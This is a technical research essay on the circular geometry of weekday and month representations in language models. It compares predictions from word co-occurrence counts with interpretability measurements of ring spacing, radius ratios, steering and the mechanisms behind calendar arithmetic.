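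Llama's weekday ring is not evenly spaced. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps between neighbouring days from 44.33 to 59.81 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B (their appendix gives 44.5 to 59.6), so the widest gap is about a third wider than the narrowest. The averaged prediction makes every gap 51.4 degrees whatever the corpus, which is about 7 degrees too wide for the narrowest gap and 8 degrees too narrow for the widest.

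This error would barely lower the mean cosine. Any arrangement of seven gaps within that range keeps the days close enough to their even positions for the mean cosine to be about 0.99. Judged by that figure alone, the averaged prediction would look nearly perfect. The cosine is good for detecting a wrong order or a badly misplaced word, but a test of spacing has to compare the gaps themselves.

### How the direct prediction can explain uneven gaps

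Only the direct prediction can produce uneven gaps. In the simplest case, unequal eigenvalues stretch the main ring into an ellipse, as they do for the text8 months, where the axis ratio is 1.17.

Take twelve months spaced evenly on a circle and stretch the circle into this ellipse, with one month at the long tip. A month that was θ degrees from the tip moves to the angle whose tangent is tan θ / 1.17:

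| Months from the tip | Angle on the circle | Angle on the ellipse | Gap from the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | – |
| 1 | 30° | 26.3° | 26.3° |
| 2 | 60° | 56.0° | 29.7° |
| 3 | 90° | 90° | 34.0° |

The other three quarters of the ellipse repeat these gaps, so neighbouring months are between 26 and 34 degrees apart. The gaps are smallest near the ends of the long axis, where the months are also furthest from the centre.

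The ellipse probably causes the smaller part of the uneven spacing in text8, since it moves no month by more than about 5 degrees. The 14% of the second eigenvector's squared length that lies outside the yearly wave moves a typical month by about 10 degrees around the ring, by a rough estimate. Some of that must be sampling noise, because text8 contains so few month pairs. Predicting the spacing directly therefore requires a larger corpus, with error bars on each gap.

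A stretched circle doesn't explain Llama's weekday gaps either. The variance between weekdays is almost equal along the ring's two axes, so an ellipse through the weekday averages can be at most about 1.1 times as long as it is wide. A ratio of 1.2 could produce the whole range of gaps, but a ratio of 1.1 only gives gaps between about 47 and 56 degrees. The measured range is wider at both ends, so individual days must be out of place.

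A direct prediction can also produce uneven gaps. In the invented week with a stronger link between Saturday and Sunday, the axis ratio was only 1.07, but the gaps ranged from 36 to 66 degrees, because changing a single entry mixes some of the higher frequencies into the main ring. An unusual pair of days in the counts could therefore explain gaps like Llama's, but testing this would require a table of weekday counts.

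### Testing the gaps

A fair test of spacing compares the true matching of predicted to measured days only with matchings that keep the calendar order and change the starting point or direction. Almost every random shuffle breaks the order, so the true matching would score higher than the shuffles for that reason alone. For the weekdays, 14 matchings keep the order, because the predicted Monday can correspond to any of the seven measured days and the week can run in either direction. If the counts explain the gaps, the correlation between predicted and measured gaps should be higher for the true matching than for the other 13.

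Seven days can provide only weak evidence under this baseline, because even the best possible result, first place out of 14 matchings, happens by chance 7% of the time. For the months, the best result is first out of 24, which happens by chance about 4% of the time. If the months were unevenly spaced only because they formed an ellipse, two or four of the 24 matchings would tie, because an ellipse looks the same after half a turn. A convincing result would need the right matching to rank first in several corpora and models, and models trained on similar text are not independent tests.

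Measuring the gaps precisely enough should not be difficult. In the test that swapped all seven days into the same passages, the adjusted scatter around each day's average was 0.23 ring radii. If the scatter is equal in all directions and independent between days, about 170 passages per day are enough to measure a gap with a standard error of 1 degree. With the unadjusted scatter of 0.65 radii, it would take about 1,400.

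Gupta and colleagues report only the range of the gaps, not the gap for each pair of days, but their code is public, so others can recompute all seven. The code also covers Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, for which they confirmed the calendar order but did not report gaps.

### May

The clearest known difference between a count-based ring and a language model is in the position of "May". The word sits off the ring in word vectors from Wikipedia, and also in Gemma when the prompt is the month name alone. When the prompt is a sentence that makes clear "May" is the month, Gemma moves it back towards its place on the ring over successive layers.

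The unfiltered counts match Gemma's result for "May" when the prompt is the bare word but not when it is a sentence, while the filtered text8 counts match only when it is a sentence. This makes sense because the filter uses neighbouring words to identify which kind of "may" is meant, which is a crude version of what context does for the model. Counts that combine all uses of "may" in one entry should therefore be compared with bare-word prompts or early layers, and filtered counts with sentences that make the month obvious.

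The text8 scores allow a rough estimate of how far one ambiguous word can move. If the other eleven months had a mean cosine of 0.96 with or without the filter, an unfiltered mean of 0.90 would require "May" to have a cosine of 0.24, which is 76 degrees from its predicted position. The real displacement is probably smaller, because a misplaced "May" also misaligns the axes and lowers the other months' scores.

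The displacement in Gemma is harder to explain than the one in the counts. The count tables use lower-case text, but Gemma's tokenizer keeps capital letters, so most uses of the verb "may" have a different token from the month "May". Surnames and sentences that begin with "May I" still share the month's token. A bare-word prompt also puts "May" at the start of the text, where the verb is more likely than it is after "in" or "since". My conjecture is that these two factors might explain the displacement in Gemma. Counts from text that keeps its capital letters would help to test this by showing how much of the displacement remains.

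Karkada and colleagues list the effect among the limitations of their theory. The ring for the other eleven months appears with or without the sentence, so the effect does not count against the claim that pair counts shape the ring.

Leaving out "May" reduces statistical power only slightly, since eleven months still have 1,814,400 possible orders. But it removes the word most likely to fail, so a comparison that leaves out "May" should report its position separately.

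### Which comparisons exist

For most models, researchers have measured the ring without comparing it with counts. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) examines a different set of vectors, those in the output projection. This is a table at the end of a language model with one fixed vector for each token, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. The paper tests whether the Gram matrix of the seven weekday vectors is approximately circulant, meaning that it has translation symmetry, in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2 9B. As with the counts, this symmetry doesn't establish the calendar order.

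These output vectors don't change with context, so they resemble word2vec's vectors more than residual-stream activations do. They would be a natural place to look for the gaps that weekday counts predict.

The table lists published work by model and word set, and may not be complete.

| Model | Words | Ring measured in the model | Prediction from counts | The two compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
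| GPT-2 | weekdays | yes, by Engels and colleagues (small) and Gupta and colleagues (XL) | none found | no |
| GPT-2 | months | yes, by Engels and colleagues (small) | yes, from Wikipedia | none found |
| Mistral 7B | weekdays | yes, by Engels and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues | none found | no |
| Mistral 7B | months | yes, by Engels and colleagues | yes, from Wikipedia | none found |
| Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | weekdays | yes, by Engels and colleagues and, with the range of gaps, Gupta and colleagues | none found | no |
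| Llama 3 8B | months | yes, by Engels and colleagues | yes, from Wikipedia | none found |
| Gemma 2 2B | months | yes, by Karkada and colleagues | yes, from Wikipedia | yes, by eye |
| Gemma 2 9B | weekdays | output vectors tested for symmetry only | none found | no |

The month comparisons for GPT-2, Mistral and Llama are the easiest to add because the month counts already exist and only suitable activations still need to be extracted. GPT-2 is an especially good candidate because the counts could come from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages it was trained on. The weekday comparisons can't be added until someone publishes the 49 counts.

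## Comparing radius and higher frequencies

Counts and activations are on different scales, and a model's own scale is arbitrary. A model whose residual stream was twice as large at every layer could give the same output, because these transformers rescale the vector before each layer uses it. Dividing the radius of the second ring, on which the words go round twice, by the radius of the first removes the units on both sides:

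r₂ / r₁ = √(λ(2) / λ(1))

A ratio of 0 means the second ring is absent. If the words are all equally far apart, all the rings are the same size and the ratio is 1. For the invented week, the ratio is √(0.442/1.254), or 0.59.

### Why the absolute size is wrong even for word vectors

The predicted radius is inaccurate even for word vectors, because word2vec's vectors reproduce the negative eigenvalues of M* as positive. M* equals M⁺ − M⁻, where M⁺ contains the patterns with positive eigenvalues and M⁻ contains those with negative eigenvalues, with the signs of the eigenvalues reversed. The inner products of the word vectors equal M⁺ + M⁻, but the prediction uses M⁺ − M⁻.

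Karkada and colleagues claim only that their predictions appear to match the frequencies and relative sizes, and they give no error figure for either.

Using the difference between M⁺ and M⁻ instead of their sum can change the ratio of the rings' radii. Suppose M⁺ contributes 1.5 to the first ring's eigenvalue and 0.7 to the second's, and M⁻ contributes 0.2 to each. The difference gives eigenvalues of 1.3 and 0.5, so the ratio of the radii is √(0.5/1.3) ≈ 0.62. The sum, which the vectors follow, gives 1.7 and 0.9, so the ratio is √(0.9/1.7) ≈ 0.73. The two ratios agree only if M⁻'s contribution is the same fraction of M⁺'s at both frequencies.

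Word2vec learns two sets of vectors. Training could stretch the second ring in one set and shrink it in the other without changing the fit, so the training objective alone doesn't determine the ratio. Karkada and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the two sets start as rotated copies of each other, in which case their sizes continue to match throughout training.

### The diagonal

The exponential curve's misfit on the diagonal changes the radius ratio but not the ranking of the rings, because adding a constant to every diagonal entry adds the same constant to every eigenvalue.

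In the invented week, raising C(0) from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the eigenvalues from 1.254, 0.442 and 0.204 to 2.254, 1.442 and 1.204. The ratio of the second radius to the first rises from 0.59 to 0.80, even though the counts between different days stay the same. The ratio can therefore depend more on how often writers repeat "Monday" than on how often they mention Monday with Tuesday.

The negative eigenvalues also affect this problem through the diagonal. A word's diagonal entry in M⁺ + M⁻ can't be smaller than its entry in M*, because contributions that partly cancel in M* add up in M⁺ + M⁻. If the entries between different words kept their proportions, real word vectors would have a relatively larger second ring than M* predicts. Cutting the number of dimensions should make the second ring relatively smaller, since it removes many weak patterns that contribute mostly to the diagonal. Both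 effects are inferences from the algebra that could be checked numerically on the Wikipedia table.

One way to avoid the diagonal is to compare differences between eigenvalues:

(λ(2) − λ(3)) / (λ(1) − λ(2))

Any constant on the diagonal cancels, and so do the units. The invented week gives 0.29 with either value of C(0). The error is larger, however, because the numerator is usually a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

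### Predicted ratios

For text8, Storan and colleagues published two eigenvalues for each of the first two month rings. The averages are 1.88 for the first ring and 0.82 for the second. The ratio of the second ring's radius to the first's is the square root of 0.82/1.88, or 0.66. These eigenvalues include the diagonal's contribution. If every diagonal entry were 0.3 lower, the ratio would be 0.57, and if every entry were 0.3 higher, it would be 0.72.

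| Counts | Second radius divided by first |
|---|---|
| Exponential decay, very many words | between 0.5 and 1 |
| Exponential decay, twelve months | between 0.52 and 1 |
| Exponential decay, seven weekdays | between 0.55 and 1 |
| Months in text8, measured | 0.66 |
| Invented week | 0.59 |
| Invented week with 1.0 added to the diagonal | 0.80 |

Almost any ratio above one half is compatible with some exponential kernel, depending on how fast the association fades, so a ratio of 0.7 in a language model would be weak evidence for the theory. The test is stricter when a particular corpus fixes the rate of decay. For twelve months, a ratio of 0.66 corresponds to an association that falls to about 58% of its previous value with each month. The third ring should then have 0.50 times the radius of the first, and a model would have to match both ratios.

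### The saddle and the calendar-date curves

The saddle shape of the months in three-dimensional plots follows from the coordinates of the first two rings. The first two principal components give a month's position on the main ring, x = r₁ cos θ and y = r₁ sin θ. The third is one axis of the second ring, so, with a suitable choice of starting point, the height is

r₂ cos 2θ = (r₂ / r₁²) · (x² − y²)

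The right-hand side describes a saddle. If January is at a high point, so is July, and April and October are at the low points. With the text8 ratio of 0.66, the height from top to bottom is about two thirds of the ring's width, so the bend is easy to see.

The plot still leaves out nearly half of the second ring, because one of the ring's two axes is the fourth component, which the plot doesn't show. A saddle is therefore good evidence that the second frequency is present, but measuring its radius requires both components.

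Twelve points trace these shapes only roughly. The 365 calendar dates that Karkada and colleagues plotted are about one degree apart and show the curves in much finer detail. Plotting a coordinate that goes round once a year against one that goes round twice gives a Lissajous curve, which can be an arch, a figure of eight or something in between, depending on where each wave starts. For the arch and the figure of eight, the radius ratio is the curve's extent along the second axis divided by its extent along the first, provided both axes use the same scale. Stretching the axes to fill the page therefore hides this ratio.

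These date curves come from Wikipedia word vectors. The theory predicts similar curves for historical years, which don't close into a loop, but with frequencies that are not whole numbers. Karkada and colleagues found those curves in the word vectors too.

### Measurements in language models

Nobody appears to have published the ratio of the second calendar ring to the first in GPT-2, Mistral, Llama or Gemma, for any layer. Karkada and colleagues plot Gemma's months and their Gram matrix but give no eigenvalues. Modell and colleagues saw a bend in Mistral 7B's rings that a second frequency would produce, but they didn't measure it.

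In Llama, on the clock-time prompts used by Gupta and colleagues, differences between days of the week account for 12.3% of the total variance on one axis of the ring and 11.2% on the other. If the model reproduced a weekday table with exponential decay, each axis of the second ring would have to account for at least 0.31 times the average of these, or about 3.6%. Gupta and colleagues report only the first three components, but others can use their code to compute the later ones.

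*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) measured the frequencies of a different quantity in Llama-3.1-8B, the sum it computes to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At layer 18, the last token of the question encodes the ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February. The sum appears as waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The rings of the months have periods of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and the leftover coordinate has a period of 2 months. Only the period of 2 is in both lists, because even sums always lead to even-numbered months.

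*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) comes closest to measuring a spectrum for Llama. It measures how well the layer 18 activations for month questions align with ideal waves of every period from 2 to 60. Further training on the questions sharpened the decimal periods but not the others. Here too the waves are functions of the sum, which can be as large as 96, and the paper measures alignment rather than radius.

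Circular probes don't help compare radius either, because a probe trained to output a circle of fixed size discards the original radius. Feucht and colleagues trained such probes on the top five components and recovered a circle at the starting day or month in layers throughout Llama, but at the last token only from layers 22 to 25.

The best evidence for higher frequencies in a large language model comes from Storan and colleagues' analysis of activations for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2. Spherical harmonics are the counterparts on a sphere of waves with one, two or three cycles, and the theory predicts that the slowest-varying harmonics appear in the first components. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components mostly contained the slowest harmonics, the next four the second-slowest, and the third-slowest followed. Storan and colleagues found this order in five of the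 seven models they examined.

Storan and colleagues also checked the objects' positions. For the slowest patterns, the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the names were shuffled. For the second-slowest, it was 0.73, compared with 0.17. In the four stargazing guides, the values were 0.55 against 0.22 for the slowest patterns and 0.39 against 0.27 for the second-slowest. So the higher patterns are present in the model, but they fit less well. Storan and colleagues did not test whether the patterns' relative size matches the text.

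Relative size may not carry over from text to model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, found that the frequency spectrum of the raw token distribution has more prominent peaks than that of a transformer. The paper leaves weekdays and months for later work.

### What can change the ratio in a model

The simplest way to measure the ratio is to average the entries of the model's centred Gram matrix by interval and put the averages into the formula for λ(k). This uses all the components, so nobody has to decide which belong to the second ring. If the words are in no particular order, the ratio will be around 1, so shuffled labels provide a baseline.

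Unrelated features can still enter the Gram matrix and shift the ratio. The table assumes that each feature lies at right angles to the rings:

| Feature added to the vectors | Value towards which the ratio moves |
|---|---|
| A separate direction of equal length for every word | 1 |
| One word, such as "May", displaced from the ring | 1 |
| A contrast between Saturday–Sunday and the other five days | 0.69 |
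| A contrast between the warm and cold halves of the year | 0 |
| The same shift for every word | no change |

The first row shows the diagonal effect again, this time inside the model. A language model has to distinguish Monday from Tuesday as well as represent their places in the week, so it probably has some separate direction for each day. These directions would enlarge the second ring relative to the first even if the model had copied the counts perfectly. The weekend row is a bigger problem because 0.69 lies well inside the predicted range, so a model with a strong weekend contrast could seem to confirm an exponential kernel that it doesn't have.

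In the star data, the first component mostly separated stars from constellations, an unrelated feature, so the slowest patterns were spread over four components instead of the three the theory requires. Averaging by interval reduces this problem for calendar words, but only if the unrelated feature doesn't vary with the day or month.

Sampling noise also acts like the first row. If the activations for each word come from different passages, random errors in the averages add to the diagonal. Using the same passages for every word removes most of this noise. To remove the rest on average, the program splits the passages into two halves and takes each inner product between an average from one half and an average from the other, so that their errors are independent.

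Context changes the radius more readily than the ratio. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that varied in how strongly they favoured one of two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and read the activation at the full stop. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre of the ring than when the day was certain. The ratio stays the same if both rings shrink by the same factor, but nobody has measured the second ring in these sentences.

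The ratio falls when different contexts rotate the ring by different amounts. Rotating the first ring by some angle rotates the second by twice that angle, so averaging over contexts shrinks the second ring more. The shifts that Gupta and colleagues measured for clock times, at most 6.3 degrees, would lower the ratio by only about 2%. Rotations of around 20 degrees would lower it by about 17%.

Normalisation can change the ratio if researchers read the activations after the model's own rescaling step. Dividing each vector by its length does not change the ratio when all the words have vectors of equal length, as they would under perfect symmetry. But the models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which can stretch one ring more than the other. Researchers sometimes also rescale the principal components to equal variance, which forces the ratio to 1. It is better to use the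 unscaled residual stream and report the ratio for every layer, since each layer's update can change the two rings by different amounts.

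## What a matching ring shows about the model

Even if a language model's ring matched the one predicted from word counts in order, gaps and relative size, the match alone would not show that the counts caused the model's ring. It also would not show that the model calculates with the ring, or that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday stands for something, such as Monday night.

### Whether the counts caused the ring

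The main alternative explanation is that the ring exists because it helps the model solve calendar problems. Engels and colleagues tested three models on their calendar sums, and counted an answer as correct if the right name scored highest among the seven days or twelve months. Feucht and colleagues later tested Llama-3.1-8B on similar questions with different wording.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct | Source |
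|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) | Engels and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) | Engels and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) | Engels and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 82% | Feucht and colleagues |

GPT-2 has both rings although it does no better than guessing. This favours an origin in the text, but less strongly than it seems to, because the ring might help with simpler tasks that these scores don't measure, such as continuing a list of weekdays. A model may also do the calculation correctly and still give a wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B got month questions wrong, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of their tests. The accuracy figures can't rule out something similar in GPT-2.

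Training on a task can create geometry without word co-occurrence. Besides their network for modular addition, Prieto and colleagues trained one to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so no two cities were correlated, but the network still learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The researchers suggest checking whether a shape follows the pattern of which inputs occur together. For calendar words, this check can't show whether the ring comes from co-occurrence or from calendar reasoning, because ordinary text contains both.

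The resemblance between word vectors and a transformer's activations is a correlation. Both are learned from text in which many patterns follow the calendar, including longer ones that pair counts don't capture. A transformer could learn the same ring from those longer patterns. Karkada and colleagues changed the counts only for word vectors. They also compared their prediction with Gemma 2 2B, which Google had already trained.

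A causal test would change the co-occurrence counts in the text, train a language model from scratch on the result, and check whether the ring changes as predicted. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Prieto and colleagues report doing this with a transformer. Training the small autoencoder on twelve artificial months was a causal test of a kind, because only the correlations in its data could have produced the ring it learned, though the autoencoder did not predict words.

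A better test would be to change the training text so that the co-occurrence theory and the arithmetic explanation predict different month orders. Deleting every sentence that names two months would be a poor test, because both explanations predict that a retrained transformer would keep its ring. The co-occurrence theory predicts this because the ring in word vectors survives the removal of the month-pair counts.

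One possible design changes each passage that names several weekdays. It keeps the first day and triples the interval from it to each of the others, so Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday become Monday, Thursday and Sunday. Days one apart end up three apart, days two apart become neighbours, and days three apart end up two apart. Applied to the invented week, this gives the rearranged kernel in which days three apart co-occur most, and whose leading ring runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Passages that state calendar facts, such as "the day after Monday is Tuesday", would stay as they are. The retrained model should have the new order if the counts cause the ring, but keep the old one if the ring exists for calendar problems.

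The prediction would have to be computed from the whole altered table, because passages with only one weekday would still link "Sunday" to "church" and "Friday" to the end of the working week. The experiment would also need control models trained on the original text, with several random starting points for each version of the text. A model the size of GPT-2 small would be enough. A milder experiment would duplicate passages that mention a chosen pair of days, such as Tuesday and Thursday, and test whether the gaps shift as the direct prediction requires.

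### Whether the model calculates with the ring

If a model uses its ring to answer calendar questions, moving the starting day to another place on the ring should change the answer. Engels and colleagues tried this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For "Two days from Monday is", they took the activation at "Monday" and changed its position in the plane of the ring to another day's, such as Thursday's. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, so no other trace of Monday remained at that token. The model should then answer "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday". They tried every possible replacement, which made 294 tests for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

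In the early layers of both models, changing only the plane had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the top five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

At layer 8 of Mistral, the score of the original answer minus that of the new one averaged −2.58 for weekdays. The scores are logarithmic, so the new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the old one. That test used the plane from a circular probe, which the researchers had fitted using the calendar labels. When they repeated it with the plane from their sparse autoencoder, which they had found without the labels, the average was −2.01, making the new answer about 7 times as probable. The autoencoder's plane also transferred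 better to other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had no effect (0.029). The result is therefore unlikely to depend on how the researchers fitted the probe.

These experiments show that the models can read the starting day from the ring, but not how they then add two days. Engels and colleagues call the rings the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, which suggests that the models add by turning the ring like a dial.

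Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds ordinary numbers (6 + 8 = 14 for six months after August) and then converts the sum to a month. To locate the addition, they searched the activation at the last token for small subspaces that hold the starting month, the duration or the answer. They tested each subspace by copying its contents from one question to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December".

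Copying the starting month or the duration worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP of layer 18, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer now worked almost every time. The model therefore combines the starting month and the duration in this MLP. The researchers found much the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

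The strongest evidence that the model works with ordinary numbers comes from copying between sums and calendar questions. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers month questions normally. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both versions, the expected number appeared in over 60% of these tests, and a month never did. The model also distinguished sums of 9 from sums of 21, although both correspond to September and so have the same position on a twelve-month ring.

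The addition depends on very few neurons. Switching off 28 of them, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in that MLP left accuracy at 86%. Sixteen of the 28 matter for months and fifteen for weekdays. Each neuron works on just one of the waves that represent the sum. Two track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them some probability shifts from the correct month to its neighbours.

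The researchers could also make the model give a different month by changing the waves directly, but only after enlarging them about tenfold. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the researchers' summary for general readers, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The copying experiments don't have this weakness because they use activations at their natural size.

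The two accounts of where the calculation begins are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token in layer 18. A model can read August from a ring, convert it to 8 and then add. The circle of answers that Engels and colleagues found at layer 25 of Mistral also fits, because in Llama a circle at the last token appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

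They conflict if "unit of computation" means that the model adds by turning the ring. The evidence is against that for Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral 7B could still work differently, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models use the mechanism they found. They tested only forward addition, not questions such as "what month is four months before July?", and did not study how the model turns a sum back into a month, a step in which the ring could play a part.

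One of their arguments against turning the ring is weaker than the rest. They found no circle at the last token in layer 18, but their probe used only the top five principal components. Those components could have mostly held information about numbers, with a calendar ring in later ones.

If Llama 3 8B adds in the same way as Llama-3.1-8B, its later layers must be able to get a month's number from its angle on the main ring by some nonlinear step. The addition needs waves with periods of 2 and 5, but a linear map from the ring's two coordinates can produce only a wave with a period of twelve months. The interventions removed everything outside the ring's plane at the month's own token, and the model still changed its answer as expected. The nonlinear step is inferred from two separate studies, and nobody has traced it.

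### Whether points between two days mean anything

The theory based on counts determines only the positions of words. M* has one row for each weekday and none for a point between two weekdays. The formulas don't determine a curve either, because many different curves pass through the same seven points. For example, cosines of frequencies 3 and 4 agree at the seven days, but halfway between Monday and Tuesday the first is 0.22 and the second is −0.22.

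A point between two days could still have a meaning if another word or phrase lies there, as "weekend" does in Mistral's cluster of features. Engels and colleagues also plotted Mistral's layer 30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase for each day lay closer to the day before, and the late phrase lay closer to the day after. The researchers took this as a sign that the ring represents time continuously.

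Wurgaft and colleagues provided more evidence for a continuous ring by moving an activation in Llama 3.1 8B along their fitted curve. They replaced the last token's activation in layer 28 with each of 50 points between one answer and another, and averaged the output probabilities over 16 questions. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, words unrelated to the question sometimes became more probable than any single day.

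To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and calculated how far the steered outputs were from it. For weekdays, the distance averaged 0.34 when steering along the ring and 0.93 along straight lines. For months, it averaged 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the second curve. The paths they found followed the ring more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

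Following the ring clearly steers the model better than cutting across it. But the curve of normal outputs, like the ring, passes through only seven averages, one for each answer, and the researchers interpolated the rest. The agreement in the gaps between days is therefore between two interpolated curves, and it does not show that the model ever uses the points in those gaps.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering much earlier in the model and got a different result. At layer 2, they moved the activation at the weekday in their sentence templates around the ring in equal steps, and measured the effect at the full stop. The output barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays, so a full turn produced a staircase with seven steps.

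They then measured, at each point on a grid covering the ring and its surroundings, how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at the full stop in layer 28. This effect was weakest in seven regions, one around each day of the week, which stretched outwards like spokes. Earlier studies had found that activations from normal inputs tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore interpret the seven regions as separate states, although they acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes such regions.

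| Model | Sensitivity between days relative to at the days, for changes along the ring | The same ratio, for changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The seven states are distinct along the ring in Llama and Mistral, but much fainter when all directions count equally. They are barely visible in GPT-2 XL. The case for separate states is therefore weakest in the GPT family, where the claim that the ring comes from text is easiest to defend.

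The staircase could have a trivial cause, since the model has to output a weekday name and there is no name for a point between two days. To check this, Gupta and colleagues removed all the weekday names from the output probabilities and measured again. The effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained. The words whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names.

The layer at which researchers steer explains much of the disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues. Llama has 32 layers, so an activation at layer 28 passes through only a few more and translates almost directly into output scores. Blending the activations for two days there blends their probabilities. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can enlarge some differences and suppress others, and the contrast between the days and the gaps grows from layer to layer.

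The effect of steering also depends on which token is steered. When Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of calendar questions as Wurgaft and colleagues, steering at the weekday token in layer 2 again gave steps, while steering at the answer position in layer 28 was smooth. Steering at the weekday produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but 0% of the time by layer 22. Steering at the answer position had no effect until layer 18, and its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. The smooth result therefore describes the answer the model is about to give. The stepped result is more relevant to predictions from word counts, because both concern the day in the text.

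The evidence from times of day also looks weaker after closer tests. If the ring worked like a clock, with each day taking up 51.4 degrees, 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees from noon. Gupta and colleagues measured shifts in Llama that go in the expected direction but reach only 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases about the weather cause. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the ring.

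They also tested whether Llama uses the small shift that remains. In 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's representation up to halfway towards the next or previous day and calculated the average predicted hour. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A move of the same length in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. But a move of that length along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with the part along the ring removed, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the test could have detected an effect. Llama does represent the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays. The original observation, however, came from Mistral, which this test did not cover.

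A point between Monday and Thursday might instead mean that the model is unsure which of the two is right. Gupta and colleagues tested this with their 6,720 sentences about two possible days. Doubt moved the activation at the full stop towards the centre of the ring, but its angle to the nearest weekday stayed at roughly a fifth of the gap between neighbouring days. When the sentence made the other day more likely, between 76% and 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

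Averaging all the activations together would have hidden this, because if half lie near Monday and half near Thursday, their average falls between the two even though no single activation does. The researchers therefore separated the two groups before averaging. For days two or three apart, they found the same pattern with five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages. For neighbouring days, the spokes are too close together to separate the groups clearly, so the evidence is weakest for doubt between days like Monday and Tuesday, where the idea of a point in between is most natural.

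All of these tests used weekdays. Months may behave differently, because a point between "June" and "July" could stand for a date late in June. The hour test could easily be adapted to check this by moving "June" halfway towards "July" in a sentence that ends just before a date, and seeing whether the model predicts a later day of the month.
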